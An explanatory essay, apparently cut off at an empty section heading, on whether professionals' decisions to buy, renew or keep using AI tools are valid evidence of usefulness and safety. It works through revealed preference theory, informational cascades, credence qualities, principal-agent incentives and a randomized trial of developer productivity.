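# Adoption decisions by professionals as evidence that AI systems are useful and safe

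## Adoption decisions as evaluation labels

An evaluation label is a recorded verdict on a single item, such as "this translation is correct", "that diagnosis is wrong" or "the first of these two answers is better". Developers collect thousands of labels to score AI systems and often to train them. An adoption label is less direct, because an evaluator treats someone's decision to use, keep or buy an AI system as a verdict on its quality. The most interesting decisions come from accountable professionals, meaning people who choose or use a tool at work and answer for the result to a client, employer, court or regulator. Doctors, engineers, lawyers, teachers and purchasing officers make such decisions every day, and many are preserved in purchase records and software logs. It is an open question whether evaluators can use those records to determine which systems are useful and which are safe,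 and the answer may well differ for the two.

A hypothetical law firm with sixty lawyers bought an AI tool a year ago to draft contracts and letters. The vendor's dashboard shows that 45 lawyers opened the tool in the past month and kept about 70% of the clauses it suggested. The subscription runs out next month, and the managing partner has to decide whether to renew it. A second firm that has never tried the tool would like to know how much it can learn from that decision.

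### Why evaluators look past test scores

The usual evidence about AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Their weak point is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two tests of the same quality ought to rank models in much the same order, but tests of safety qualities often agreed only weakly. Rankings from BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported test of social bias, were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since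 their designers may hold different and equally defensible ideas of what "bias" is, but that is little help to a buyer who sees only one score.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding benchmark, because of contamination, the leaking of test material into the data that models learn from. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation after an audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were defective. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

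METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares scores of this kind with professional judgment. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source software project. They reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without knowing whether a human or a machine had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the figure is a poor guide to today's models, but the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is harder to dismiss. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) describes the gap from the customer's side, with a developer who switches to the model with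 the top score and finds that it does no better, or does worse, on their own code.

Companies can inflate rankings based on preference votes by publishing only their best results. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few large companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the top score. Asking users directly inside products works no better. Henley (2024) writes in *Evaluating your AI models in the wild* that fewer than 10% of users ever touch the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that the answers are biased and noisy.

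### Four decisions under one name

People speak of "adoption" as one thing, but the law firm has at least four decisions to its name, and different people make them.

A junior lawyer who reads an indemnity clause suggested by an AI system and keeps it has accepted a single output. The lawyer knows the client and the deal, can see the whole clause, and risks a correction from a partner or, at worst, a malpractice claim. The opposite decision is an override, in which a professional rejects a system's recommendation in a particular case. Acceptances are plentiful but noisy. When METR showed project maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68%. Acceptance also varies with an agent's track record. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes proposed by coding agents, found that projects accepted 37% of fixes from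 an agent they had never dealt with and 70% from an agent with twenty or more merged changes. Some of that difference is presumably earned trust, but some may come from habit or from projects that approve most changes with little review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 proposals by hand and concluded that outcomes alone cannot measure an agent's performance, because they reflect both the agent's ability and each project's way of working.

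The associate decides separately, over weeks, whether to keep using the tool. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew on sixteen interviews across medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. They define this kind of adoption as voluntary and consistent use, and distinguish it from reliance, the rate at which people replace their own first judgment with the system's. A regular user learns how often drafts need rework and which kinds of document the tool handles badly, which no single output shows. The user also risks working time and reputation. One interviewee from the legal field said it was now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work, so professionals may leave a licence unused more out of embarrassment than because the product is poor.

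The managing partner decides whether to renew the tool after a year of experience with it, most of which is other people's experience, relayed through the dashboard, a few complaints, and two colleagues who love the tool. The partner risks the fee and some pride, having championed the purchase. Analysts combine decisions like this one into retention, the share of users or customers who are still active after a given time. Some analysts treat retention as a sign of a model's capability.

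The original purchase was the least informed of these decisions. A committee saw a demonstration, the vendor's claims and perhaps a table of benchmark scores. Its members put the firm's money and their own standing at risk, but few of them draft contracts. Yu and colleagues note that a hospital may likewise buy a tool whether or not its clinicians later use it. If the committee bought the tool because of its benchmark scores, the purchase adds no information to those scores, and an evaluator who treats it as independent confirmation is counting them twice.

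### The case for trusting the chooser

A good argument for adoption labels is that the associate knows more about the work than anyone could write into a test set. For example, they know that this client hates long recitals, that one partner strikes out every "hereinafter", and that the counterparty's lawyer will fight over the liability cap. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) call the variety in how people phrase requests, rework outputs and repurpose tools "user entropy", and they complain that benchmarks treat it as statistical noise. People who choose a tool for their own work have already taken this variety into account.

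Professionals also face consequences for mistakes. Some AI vendors promise to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but one of the people Yu and colleagues interviewed said that, to the client, the lawyer remains the "sole responsible party for any mistakes". A hired annotator loses very little by labelling a clause carelessly, but a lawyer who files it without due care can lose a client or a licence.

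Professionals also judge a tool on real, new work. A contract that a client requested this morning cannot have leaked into last year's training data. The vendor cannot prepare the next three hundred contracts as it would a demonstration, and a user who loses an hour a week to the tool is likely to notice while working through them. Pooling the decisions of a thousand firms should largely cancel out individual misjudgments, provided that the firms judged independently. If most of them bought the tool because their rivals had, their errors are shared and pooling does not remove them.

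### From Samuelson to "system use"

Economists have long reasoned this way. Before 1938 they explained demand by supposing that shoppers maximise utility, which nobody could measure with any certainty. Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead. A shopper who takes one basket of goods when they could have afforded another has shown that they prefer the first. This inference from what people choose to what they want is called revealed preference, and theorists have since worked out which patterns of choice support it. But even a sound inference of this kind shows only what people want. Drawing conclusions about welfare, meaning how well off the chooser and others affected by the choice are, takes a further step. For example, a law firm could sincerely want a tool that leaves its clients worse off.

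Decades before chatbots, researchers who study business software had the same problem: they needed a way to measure whether a computer system was a success. The obvious candidate was how much people used it. In *Information Systems Success*, DeLone and McLean (1992) sorted the field's measures into six categories: system quality, information quality, use, user satisfaction, impact on individuals and impact on organisations. They found 27 empirical studies that took use as a measure of success, and judged it probably the most objective measure and the easiest to quantify. But they held that use indicates success only when it is voluntary, because people who are required to use a system will log in just as often whether it is good or bad.

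Seddon (1997), in *A Respecification and Extension of the DeLone and McLean Model*, thought the restriction too weak. He argued that the 1992 model ran together three meanings of "use": a stand-in for the benefits people get from a system, a behaviour that researchers try to predict, and a step that has to happen before any benefit or harm follows. Only the first measures success, and it does so badly when a system is meant to save time, because people then spend fewer hours using the better system. An unused system is a failure because it yields no benefits, but a heavily used one is not necessarily a success. Seddon instead measured success by net benefits, meaning all past and expected benefits less all costs, and he insisted that nobody can calculate them without first deciding whose point of view counts. He still accepted that hours and frequency of use can serve as a proxy for benefits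 where people freely use similar systems and have similar skills.

Later data lean towards Seddon but are inconclusive. Gelderman (1998) surveyed Dutch managers and found that satisfaction with a system correlated with performance (r = 0.42), while usage had no significant relation to it. The data came from a questionnaire, so respondents who tended to answer positively could have inflated the correlation with satisfaction. *Assessing the Validity of IS Success Models* tested both models on 274 users of a university's student information system, whose use was partly voluntary, and both fitted reasonably well. Part of the difficulty is that system usage, according to *Reconceptualizing System Usage*, has no widely accepted definition.

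Henley's account of a feature at Microsoft could illustrate Seddon's argument. Usage looked decent from the first days, and people came back several times. Fuller logs then showed that people were accepting the feature's suggestions and immediately undoing them. They came back because the first attempt had not been good enough.

AI companies now give their customers much the same warning. In a course for organisations that roll out Claude, Anthropic separates breadth (how many members use Claude) from depth (how much they rely on it), and says that such signals "tell you Claude is being used, not what that use produced". In its example, only about ten percent of a department's members are active because most of the staff have not had their training session, not because of the model's quality. The course also advises against turning the numbers into quotas, since people then aim for the number.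 OpenAI's *Gather appropriate evidence of value* (2026) lists adoption as one of five kinds of evidence, beside efficiency, quality, safe operation and team outcomes. It does not count attendance at a demonstration as adoption, and it distinguishes first use from repeat use. It also treats a human review step as evidence that a control exists, but not as proof that errors never occur, a distinction buyers could also make. Both companies have an interest in high usage figures, which makes their caution more believable.

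### When the label would be valid

If the managing partner renews, another firm can conclude from the renewal that the tool is good only if five things are true.

Adoption counts as evidence only if users chose the tool freely. If the partners told every associate to use it, the 45 active users are DeLone and McLean's captive users, and neither their activity nor a renewal based on it shows that they would have chosen the tool themselves.

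An adoption decision is evidence of a quality only if the person deciding can observe that quality. A lawyer can see within minutes whether a draft contract reads well, but not whether its indemnity clause will hold up in a dispute six years from now or whether the vendor keeps client documents confidential. These are credence attributes, which buyers cannot judge even after using a product. Much of what people mean by "safe" is of this kind, so adoption is likely to be better evidence of usefulness than of safety.

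A firm's decision to adopt or drop a tool can be rational for the firm but wrong as a label if the firm's interests differ from its client's. Economists call the client the principal and the firm, which decides on the client's behalf, the agent. Yu and colleagues interviewed lawyers who said that AI tools can make legal work cheaper for clients, who pay by the hour, and that some firms encourage the tools so that their lawyers can take on more clients. A firm with no new clients waiting has the opposite incentive, and might drop an excellent tool because it halves the bill. A firm that charges fixed fees might keep a sloppy tool because it is fast.

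The firm must have real alternatives. Over the year it has stored four hundred templates in the vendor's format and trained its staff on the vendor's menus. The money, time and risk of moving to another system are its switching cost. If that cost keeps the firm from moving to a better tool, the firm is locked in, and its renewal shows only that the switching cost outweighs the expected benefit of moving.

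Finally, adoption is good evidence only if the tool's effects on outsiders are small. When the tool invents a court citation and the associate misses it, a judge's clerk and the opposing side spend hours discovering the error. This is an externality, a harm or benefit to someone other than the chooser, and the people affected have no say in whether the firm renews the tool.

Even if all five hold, the neighbouring firm should ask which lawyers and tasks the renewal reflects. Fifteen of the sixty lawyers did not open the tool last month, and the rest may have used it for routine letters and done the difficult contracts by hand. That would be a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks in the data differ systematically from those left out. A 70% acceptance rate on routine letters is weak evidence for a firm that works mainly in court.

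## What a choice can reveal in theory

Even if the law firm chose its drafting tool freely, with its own money, after trying several rivals, the choice would reveal less than one might expect. Economists have worked out how much such a choice can reveal. That amount is an upper limit on what adoption labels can reveal, since real purchases are also shaped by mandates, discounts and sales pitches.

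### The axioms and Afriat's theorem

Samuelson's shopper revealed a preference by taking one basket of goods when another was affordable. This choice is informative only if the shopper does not reveal the opposite preference a week later. Economists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, states it as the rule that someone who has chosen x when y was available cannot choose y on another occasion when x is available.

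The weak axiom rules out only direct reversals. A buyer could satisfy it and still reveal a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys a stronger condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which rules out such cycles.

To see how it works, suppose the firm licenses two AI tools by the seat, one for drafting and one for legal research. Let xₜ be the bundle of seats it buys in year t and pₜ that year's prices. Its spending is pₜ·xₜ, meaning each quantity times its price, added up. If another bundle xₛ would have cost no more that year (pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ), the firm could have had xₛ and took xₜ instead. Economists write this as xₜ R xₛ, or "xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ". If xₛ would have been strictly cheaper, they write xₜ P xₛ. GARP holds when the records contain no chain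 of the form

x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K, with x_K P x₁.

In year one, a drafting seat costs $100 and a research seat costs $200. The firm buys 10 drafting seats and 20 research seats for $5,000, when 20 drafting seats and 10 research seats would have cost $4,000. In year two the prices swap, and the firm buys 20 drafting seats and 10 research seats for $5,000, when its year-one bundle would have cost $4,000. The firm has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, and no stable ranking on which more seats are better can explain both purchases. Without some restriction like "more is better", no record of purchases could contradict the theory, because a buyer who was indifferent between all bundles could buy anything.

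Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, for any finite set of purchases, the following three statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per year, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of years s and t.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function U explains every purchase, in that no bundle the firm could have bought for the same money has a higher U than the one it did buy.

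One can read uₜ as the satisfaction the firm gets from its bundle in year t and λₜ as the value of an extra dollar that year. The inequality then means that another year's bundle can be better than this year's only if it costs more, and by no more than the extra cost is worth. It is easy to see why a utility maximiser satisfies GARP, because a cycle would require U(x₁) ≥ U(x₂) ≥ … ≥ U(x_K) > U(x₁), which is absurd. The surprising part is the converse. Given numbers that satisfy the inequalities, one can write down a suitable utility function directly:

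U(x) = the smallest, over all years t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

So utility maximisation of this kind implies only that purchases are consistent, and a computer can check this with simple linear programming.

A firm's choices can pass the test and still fit more than one ranking. A hypothetical second firm buys 20 drafting and 10 research seats when drafting is cheap, and the reverse when research is cheap. It spends $4,000 each year, and the other bundle would have cost $5,000, so it never turned down either bundle for the other. With both λs set to 1, Afriat's inequalities hold for u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 500, which ranks the second bundle higher, and also for u₁ = 500 and u₂ = 0, which ranks the first higher. The example illustrates the warning in Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* that finite choice data can leave the underlying ordering underdetermined. A single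 renewal is even weaker evidence, because one purchase on its own always passes the test.

Satisfying the axioms also doesn't show good judgement, because a partner who always bought the tool with the best-looking interface would satisfy them.

### Whose ranking it is

At best, an outsider can learn from a choice how the chooser ranked the available options, given what the chooser believed. The managing partner decides on the renewal, and their ranking may differ from the associates' and certainly need not match the clients'.

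A firm chooses only from its shortlist, so picking the best of three poor tools shows only that the firm ranks that tool first of the three. Even that may be too strong, since the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long argued that people sometimes cannot rank two options at all. Osmani explains that they can then still pick a "maximal" option, meaning one to which they prefer no other, even if it is not the best. If the partner cannot rank tools A and B, buying A reveals only that the partner did not prefer B.

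Beliefs matter because the partner compares expected results. The partner picks A over B if E[U(A)] ≥ E[U(B)], where U is the value the partner places on a result and E is an average weighted by the partner's own probabilities. A partner who strongly values confidentiality may buy A in the mistaken belief that it keeps all client documents in the country, and end up with less confidentiality. An outsider who sees only the purchase cannot separate what the partner wanted from what the partner believed.

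Sen's objection to revealed preference applies even when the chooser has no mistaken beliefs. In his best-known example, a guest declines the last apple on the table to avoid looking greedy, but would take one if there were two. The guest is rational but violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Similarly, a procurement official who never wants to be seen taking the cheapest bid will choose B over the cheaper A when only those two are on offer, but A over B once a still cheaper C comes in. An analyst who did not know the motive would conclude that the official's view of A and B had changed.

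In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay, quotes his example. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, because your own welfare is at stake. If it leaves you no worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act, that is commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", and that measuring it requires introspection and discussion as well as observing choices.

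Accountable professionals often act on commitment. A doctor may use a slower diagnostic tool because patients can follow its explanations, even though it makes the doctor's workday longer. That choice is poor evidence about the doctor's welfare but rather good evidence about the patients' welfare, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know. The gap Sen describes between choice and personal welfare therefore does not always count against adoption labels, but the evaluator has to know whether a choice came from commitment, convenience or fear of blame.

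Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, shows how completely such motives can hide well-being. In his example a person's well-being depends on two things: how much they like the chosen option, f, and the guilt they feel for not picking the most virtuous one, where g measures virtue:

well-being = f(chosen option) − α × [highest available g − g(chosen option)].

If α is large, the person always picks the most virtuous option. Their guilt is then zero and their well-being equals f, which had no influence on the choice. Observers can learn g from the choices but nothing about f, even though the choices are perfectly consistent. This is also a fair description of defensive professional practice if virtue is taken to mean being easy to defend in front of a disciplinary board. If a hospital's staff always pick the most defensible system, their choices may reveal a great deal about what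 is defensible but nothing about which system they would be better off with.

### Inconsistent choosers

People's choices often do not fit a single ranking. Suppose the associates pick whichever of tools A and B comes first on the firm's list of approved software. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call a feature like list order an ancillary condition, meaning it may affect behaviour but should not matter to someone who evaluates the result. They propose to keep only the preferences that hold under every such condition. They write x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The associates' choices between A and B conflict, so P* does not rank them. But if the associates never choose tool C when A or B is available, then A P* C and B P* C, and an evaluator can call a move from C to either of the others an improvement.

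P* is never circular, however erratic a person's choices are. If A P* B, B P* C and C P* A all held, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would be ruled out by another. But people always choose something, if "none of these" counts as an option. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that anything a person would pick from a set, under conditions the analyst accepts, is an optimum in that set as judged by P*. Every other criterion with this property makes fewer distinctions than P*.

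However, P* ranks few options when many choices conflict. An analyst can rank more of them by excluding choices that people made while confused or manipulated, such as purchases made straight after a misleading demonstration. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions but want analysts to state and justify them, since an analyst's own opinions could influence what is excluded.

P* treats conflicting choices as equals. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, take sides. In their model of online media, a person has an impulsive System 1, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a forward-looking System 2, whose preferences they treat as the person's real ones. Each item is worth v on average to System 2 until System 2 has had enough, and costs W, the value of doing something else. After each item System 2 still wants more with probability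 q. Once it has had enough, the person would like to leave but can do so only when System 1 lets go, and each item hooks System 1 into one more with probability p. The expected session length T and net utility S are

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and if the second expression is negative the person stays away altogether.

With W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, a person consumes 5 items on average and gains 2.5 units of utility when p = 0. If the company makes its content more compulsive and p rises to 0.5, the session grows to 6 items and the gain shrinks to 1.5. At p = 0.71, the session reaches 7.5 items and the gain is zero. Any further increase makes the person quit. In general, when a company in the model can vary only p, the setting that maximises use leaves the user with no gain. If the company had instead kept p at zero and made the content interesting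 for longer, raising q to 0.87, the average session would also have been about 7.5 items, but the gain would have been 3.75. The company can't tell from session lengths alone which change it has made. The result holds even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants only to make its users happy.

The model was designed for feeds of posts and videos, and an associate with a filing deadline is presumably less likely to keep going for one more item. The model also gives some support to adoption labels. In it, System 2 decides whether to visit and foresees what System 1 will do. A user who keeps coming back therefore expects to be no worse off for visiting, although a longer session need not be a better one. If something similar holds at work, a considered decision to renew is better evidence than the number of hours of use.

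Foresight helps less if the tool changes what its users want. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI systems can persuade people and shape their options while serving them, so revealed preferences are not always independent evidence of welfare. An associate who learned to draft with the tool may prefer its clauses simply because they are familiar.

### Why defer to choice at all

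Economists still start from choice despite these objections, mainly because the alternative is usually somebody else's opinion. An evaluator who decides that the associates are wrong to like a tool has to replace their ranking with another, while knowing less about their work and having less at stake. Bernheim gives three possible grounds for deference: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of respecting them may lead to better government, or choice may deserve respect for its own sake. Thoma (2020) defends Bernheim and Rangel's framework against criticism from the economist Robert Sugden, presenting it as a way to measure welfare without paternalism by deferring to people's own views of what is good for them. On this view, choice is the least paternalistic evidence available, even though it may be flawed.

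That argument is strong for decisions about a person's own life but weaker for professional decisions. It is paternalistic to overrule a patient's choice of treatment for the patient's own good, but not to question a hospital's choice of software on behalf of its patients, because the patients did not make that choice.

A second difficulty is that Bernheim and Rangel's approach does not help an evaluator. They avoid the problem of hidden well-being by defining welfare in terms of choice, rather than treating choices as evidence of something else. But an adoption label is useful to an evaluator only if it reflects the quality of the tool, and whether it does is a question of probability.

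### Adoption as a noisy test

Doctors read a test result by comparing how often sick and healthy people test positive. An evaluator can read an adoption in the same way. Call a tool good if it leaves users better off than they would be without it, and suppose that half of all tools are good. Firms adopt 80% of the good tools they consider and 40% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an adopted tool is good is

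P(good | adopted) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, the ratio of the two adoption rates. Here it is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so one adoption doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1.

Now suppose firms want to tell clients they use AI, and the vendor offers a steep discount. Firms still adopt 80% of good tools, but they also adopt 70% of bad ones. The ratio falls to 1.14, and an adoption raises the probability that the tool is good only from 0.50 to 0.53. Switching costs can similarly make renewals weaker evidence, because they keep firms from dropping bad tools.

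Pressure to buy weakens refusals less than purchases as evidence. A refusal lowers the probability to 0.25 in the first case and to 0.40 in the second. When firms are under strong pressure to buy, an evaluator can learn more from the few that refuse than from the many that buy, but vendors publish lists of their customers and not of the firms that declined.

Two adoptions are stronger evidence than one if the firms judged the tool separately. The ratios multiply, so the odds become 4:1 and the probability rises to 0.80. But suppose the second firm buys whatever the first one bought. It would have followed the first firm's adoption whether the tool was good or bad, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.67.

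### How copying becomes a cascade

Two papers from 1992, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, showed that even careful and rational people will copy other people's choices.

In a simple model, firms decide one after another whether to adopt a tool that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm runs a private trial that is right two times out of three, so each trial has a likelihood ratio of 2. The firm sees what earlier firms decided but not their trial results. It adopts if the tool is more likely to be good than bad, and follows its own trial result if the odds are even.

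The first firm acts on its trial result, so everyone can infer that result from its decision. If it adopts, the second firm starts from odds of 2:1 in favor of the system. If the second firm's own trial goes well, it adopts. If the trial goes badly, the odds return to even and it declines. Either way, its decision also reveals its trial result.

Suppose that both adopt. The third firm then starts from odds of 4:1. A bad trial would only lower these to 2:1, so the firm adopts whatever its trial shows. Its decision therefore reveals nothing about the result, and the fourth firm is in the same position, as is every firm after it. This is an informational cascade. Every firm has acted sensibly on what it knew, but from the third onwards the trial results have no effect on any firm's decision.

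An outsider who sees a thousand adoptions in a row should put the probability that the tool is good at 0.80, the same as after two. If the first two firms disagree, their decisions cancel out and the process starts again, so a cascade of adoption or rejection eventually begins. The chance that a bad tool ends in universal adoption is (1/3)² / [(1/3)² + (2/3)²] = 0.2.

Banerjee's example has a hundred diners choosing between two restaurants. They all start with a very slight reason to favour restaurant A, but 99 have private information that B is better. If the one diner whose information favours A chooses first, they may all end up at A.

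Real markets are messier, but something similar happens. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists while the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, popularity varied widely between identical settings, and a song's quality, measured in a control condition, poorly predicted its popularity. This was not a pure cascade, because songs near the top of a list also get more attention. The stakes also differ, since a listener risks only a few minutes and a law firm risks its clients. But a firm that shortlists the market leaders also lets earlier buyers decide which products it considers.

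Cascades are at least fragile. Suppose that after those thousand adoptions someone publishes a single unfavourable trial, no more accurate than any firm's private one. The public odds drop from 4:1 to 2:1, and if the next firm's own trial goes badly, its odds fall to 1:1 and it declines. One published trial can undo the consensus because the thousand adoptions rested on the results of only two trials.

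### Qualities that buyers cannot check

So far this section has treated a tool as simply good or bad, but real tools have many qualities, and buyers can judge some much better than others. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), distinguished search qualities, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience qualities, which they discover through use. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which are too costly to judge even after use. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, and has to trust the surgeon that it was.

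For the drafting tool, the price per seat is a search attribute, how often drafts need rework is an experience attribute, and whether the vendor lets client documents leak is a credence attribute. Each has its own likelihood ratio, which also depends on the decision. The original purchase is informative about the price but hardly about rework, because the committee had only seen a demonstration. A renewal a year later is informative about both. Neither decision is informative about leaks if nobody at the firm could have noticed one, because the firm would have bought and renewed a leaky tool as readily as a secure one.

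Whether an error rate is an experience attribute or a credence attribute can depend on the size of the buyer. Suppose that one contract in 5,000 contains a serious error that the firm would notice. A firm that drafts 400 contracts a year has about a 92% chance of seeing none, so its renewal is almost worthless as evidence about the error rate. A thousand such firms would see about 80 errors between them, so the group as a whole could judge the rate from experience even though a single firm practically could not.

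### Agents who answer for only part of the work

Even a quality that the chooser can see affects the decision only if the chooser has a reason to care about it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom examined this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, an agent divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The principal wants both done but can measure only the first, and pays a bonus b for each unit of it. The agent's cost of effort is C(t₁ + t₂), so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other.

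An extra hour earns the agent b on the first task and nothing on the second, so for any b above zero the agent puts all paid effort into the first. If the work is worthless without the second task, the principal does better to set b at zero, pay a fixed wage, and rely on the agent's willingness to do a reasonable amount of both. By the same reasoning, Holmström and Milgrom thought it could be a mistake to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, because teachers would drop whatever the tests left out.

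Professionals who choose AI systems are often agents who are judged on only some of the qualities that matter. A purchasing officer may have to answer for price and delivery date but not for errors that surface three years later. Adoptions will then reflect the measured qualities, and the others only so far as they are correlated with the measured ones. Sometimes the correlation is negative, for example when tools are fast because they skip checks. Suppose that half of all tools are fast, that 30% of fast tools and 70% of slow ones are careful, and that officers adopt 80% of fast tools and 40% of slow ones. Half of all tools are careful, but only 43% of adopted tools are. So even though every officer did their job, adoption is evidence *against* care in this case.

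If vendors' revenue depends on adoption, they have a strong incentive to improve the qualities buyers can see rather than those they can't, and the gap between the two may widen as the market matures.

### Where more data helps

Having millions of records solves the simplest of these problems. If firms judge independently and merely make mistakes, each adoption has a ratio above 1 and the evidence accumulates. Even at a ratio of 1.14, eleven independent adoptions in a row raise the probability above 0.80, compared with two at the higher ratio used earlier. Pooling records also helps with rare errors that firms do notice.

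But the evaluator must know how often firms adopt good and bad tools. Suppose a tool is bad, and discounts lead firms to adopt bad tools 70% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't know about the discounts still assumes 40%. Of the first twenty firms, fourteen adopt. The evaluator computes odds of 2¹⁴/3⁶, or about 22:1, and is 96% sure that the tool is good. After a hundred firms, seventy of which adopt, the odds are over five million to one, so the additional data has made the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. A colleague who knew the true rate would have put the probability that the tool is good at 36% after twenty firms and 6% after a hundred.

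Once professionals are copying each other in a cascade, further adoptions add no evidence about whether a tool is good. The results of their private trials would settle that question quickly, and even knowing who decided before seeing the others' choices would help. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, more usage logs can't distinguish a compulsive tool from a valuable one either, because both can produce the same sessions. More purchases also don't correct a mistaken belief that every buyer shares.

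Credence attributes, which users can't readily judge even after using a product, are the hardest case. If firms adopt secure and leaky tools at the same rate, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million adoptions provide no evidence about security. If the agents' incentives reward speed at the expense of care, extra adoptions push the estimate further in the wrong direction unless the evaluator allows for this. The remedy in both cases is to examine the quality directly. A firm worried about its indemnity clauses would learn more by paying a specialist to read fifty of them than by counting another thousand renewals.

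## Trials that compare use with measured benefit

The most direct way to check an adoption label is to measure whether the people who use a tool are better off for it. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the tool to people or tasks at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If they also record how much people used the tool and what they thought of it, they can compare the choice to use it with the measured benefit. Several teams have done this since 2025 with software developers, doctors and students, and often found that the two did not match.

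### Slower with AI, and sure of the opposite

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of METR's two trials. Sixteen developers listed tasks that needed doing in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude models from early 2025.

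The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. The result of interest was the relative change in completion time,

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. It came to +19%, so a job that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes. The developers had forecast 46 minutes. After the study, having done all the work, they still put it at 48. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut in time and machine learning researchers a 38% cut.

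Judged only by the developers' choices, the tools would have looked like a success. AI was optional on the AI-allowed tasks, yet developers used it in about 84% of those for which Becker and colleagues had labelled screen recordings. Retention on Cursor was also high. The developers were experienced, knew the code well and had other maintainers reviewing their work, so conditions were close to ideal for trusting their choices.

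The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is understandable because they did each task only once. A developer who finishes a task in 71 minutes with AI doesn't find out that it would have taken 60 minutes without it. Without that comparison, time saved is more like a credence attribute, which users can't easily verify even after use, than an experience attribute.

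Some developers told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort. One possible explanation of the slowdown is that they traded speed for ease, though the evidence for this was unclear. If so, their continued use was good evidence that AI made the work easier, and an evaluator would be wrong only to treat it as evidence that AI made the work faster. But the developers also wrongly said AI had made them faster when asked directly, so a preference for easier work can't fully explain the results.

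The 19% figure is weak evidence that AI slows programmers down now. The estimate is rough because there were so few developers, and METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, of +2% to +39%. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that AI had little to add. The models are also long out of date. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured times is harder to dismiss, because developers using a better model still can't see how long the work would have taken without AI.

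### The tasks that never reached the trial

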